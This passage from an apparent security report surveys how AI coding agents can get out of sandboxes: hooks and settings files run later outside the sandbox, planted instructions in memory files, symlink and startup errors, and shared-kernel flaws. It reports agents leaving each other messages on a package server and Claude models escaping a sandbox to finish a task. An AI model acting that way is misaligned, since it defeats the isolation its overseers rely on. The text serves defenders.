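A shared service can also connect sandboxes that are supposed to be separate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents leaving messages for each other on the package server, although OpenAI had given many of them no way to communicate. OpenAI responded by creating more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access. Giving each sandbox its own package server would presumably prevent the messages, but it would cost more to run and wouldn't fix a flaw in the server itself.

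### Project files that a trusted program later runs

Files the agent writes in the project can take effect later outside the sandbox, when the editor loads a settings file, Git runs a hook, or the user starts the build from an ordinary terminal. The sandbox correctly allowed the write, but it has no control over how the file is used afterward.

Protected paths cover some of the files that programs load automatically, but this protection works only if the list of paths includes every such file. Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (June 2026) reproduces a vulnerability record describing how Cursor could run hooks from a project's Claude Code settings file without specific approval. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0.

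That omission was a bug, but the problem behind it will recur. The settings file belonged to another company's product and became dangerous to Cursor users once Cursor also began running hooks from it. A new editor feature or a newly installed tool can create the same problem. Vendors have to update their lists whenever their own products load something new, and they can't know about every other program on the user's machine.

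Ordinary tests and build scripts have to stay writable, so this part of the weakness comes from the design. OpenAI recommends reviewing the agent's changes and prefers workflows that deliver them as a patch, a list of changed lines that the user can apply or reject. This helps when the patch is short, but users may review a patch of several thousand lines no more carefully than a long series of approval prompts.

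Users can also keep running the project's code inside a sandbox or container after the agent has finished. That protects them from a hostile test they missed in review. But the code may later go to a build server or a colleague's computer, which needs its own limits.

A file can cause trouble later even if it contains no program. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md and saved memory at the start of a session, so an instruction planted there can influence the agent every time it starts. Anthropic expects this threat to grow as agents keep more context between sessions, and says checks at startup will need to become more common. A planted instruction is less certain to work than a hook because the model may not follow it, but the user may find it harder to recognise as hostile.

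### Errors in working out the boundary

A user may think of the limit as "this project", but the product has to turn that into exact paths, hosts and exceptions. If it gets any of these wrong, the operating system enforces the wrong boundary.

Symbolic links are a common source of such mistakes. A link inside an allowed folder can point to a file outside it, so a path can appear to be inside the project when the actual file isn't. Anthropic therefore says that a product must find out where a link leads before it checks the path.

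The contents of a folder can also change while the agent is working. If a protected Claude Code settings file becomes a link during a session, the sandbox also protects the link's target, but only from the next command onwards. A sandbox that calculates its limits before each command can't easily account for every change that happens while the command runs.

Some flaws come from the order of events at startup. In one reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, Claude Code ran a project's hooks before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing such configuration. The sandbox wouldn't have contained those hooks because they run outside it.

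Mistakes can also arise when products combine the user's settings with the project's and the company's. Until version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could turn the unsandboxed retry back on after a user had turned it off in their own settings. The user's choice now takes priority.

An update can fix each of these errors, but new settings and exceptions can introduce others. Plaskett considers it hard to work out what a product should allow because the permission system and the sandbox affect each other. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their sandbox code, so outside researchers can look for mistakes, but the settings on a particular machine may not match the published policy.

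Users can test some of a sandbox's restrictions themselves. Codex has a built-in tool that runs a chosen program under its sandbox, and Anthropic suggests asking Claude to attempt a few harmless operations that the sandbox should block. These tests can reveal that the sandbox is off or badly configured, but they can't show that every unusual path is safe.

### Flaws in a shared kernel

Command sandboxes share the host's kernel, as containers do, so a kernel flaw can defeat either one even if its settings are perfect.

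Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that could let a program break out of a container, affected major distributions with kernels released since 2017, and a security update is available, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel*. Linux developers committed the fix on 1 April 2026, the flaw was publicly disclosed on 29 April, and working attack code was available within a day of the disclosure, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*. A machine whose owner installed updates only every few months could have remained exposed for some time.

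The seccomp filter in Codex mainly blocks network access. A much stricter filter would expose less of the kernel to attack, but it would probably break some of the compilers and development tools that agents have to run.

An update can remove a known kernel flaw, but because sandboxes and containers share a kernel by design, any unreported flaw in that kernel threatens all of them.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview broke out at least once in each of 18 test scenarios. The researchers had put a known weakness in every scenario and told the model to escape. The result shows what a capable model can do with a badly configured or outdated container, but doesn't measure how likely escape is from a well-maintained one. According to *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary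 from the UK's AI Security Institute, every successful breakout in the first round of tests, with earlier models, used a weakness that was already public. Careful configuration and timely updates would have removed those weaknesses.

An agent may also try to escape without being asked. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, though it doesn't say how often or how they did it. Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They also cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor at minimum and add a container inside it.

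### What stronger measures would close

A virtual machine, narrower credentials and inspection of encrypted traffic each help with different parts of the problem.

| Remaining escape | Virtual machine | Narrower credentials | Inspection of encrypted traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent through an approved host | No | Reduces what a command can fetch and leak | Yes for disguised destinations; partly for uploads |
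| Local service with greater rights | Yes for services on the host that the machine can't contact | Only if the service checks them | Rarely |
| Project files run later outside | No, if the files return to the host | Reduces the damage | No |
| Errors in working out the boundary | Some | Reduces the damage | Some network errors |
| Flaws in a shared kernel | Yes, unless the hypervisor also has a flaw | Reduces the damage | No |

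A virtual machine gives the strongest protection against kernel flaws because it runs its own kernel. Limits enforced inside the machine may still fail if hostile code compromises that kernel. Anthropic says that two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would keep working even if an agent gained full control of it.

The Cowork upload happened from inside a working virtual machine, and OpenAI's research models were also running in isolated virtual computers. In both cases, data or requests left through a connection the machine was supposed to have. A virtual machine also can't make a project file safe to run on the host afterwards. It can simplify the boundary, because everything stays outside unless someone mounts or connects it, but mistakes in those mounts and network rules can still expose files.

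Narrower credentials mostly limit the damage after another control has failed. Cowork's virtual machine receives a single-session token with reduced rights, and Anthropic can revoke it without revoking the user's own login. If hostile code steals the token, it gets less access for less time. Narrower credentials wouldn't by themselves have stopped the Cowork upload, because the attacker supplied a credential for their own account. Anthropic also needed the proxy to reject credentials that didn't belong to the session.

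Narrower credentials are most useful when the agent needs a remote service that can restrict a token to one repository or to read-only access. They don't help with a local service that requires no credentials, and they don't prevent a hostile build script from deleting the user's files.

A proxy that decrypts traffic can check which service a program actually reaches, instead of relying on the host name the program gives. It can also check which account a request uses and whether the request uploads or only retrieves data. Anthropic fixed the Cowork problem this way. The proxy has to filter the traffic as well as decrypt it, though. Claude Code decrypts traffic for credential masking but doesn't filter the contents, so a company that wants filtering has to provide its own proxy and install that proxy's certificate inside the sandbox.

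Even a proxy that reads every request can't reliably recognise stolen data. A program can encode a file before sending it, and source code sent to the wrong repository may look much the same as source code sent to the right one. Rules that limit which accounts and operations the agent can use are therefore likely to work better than searching for secrets, but someone has to write them separately for each service.
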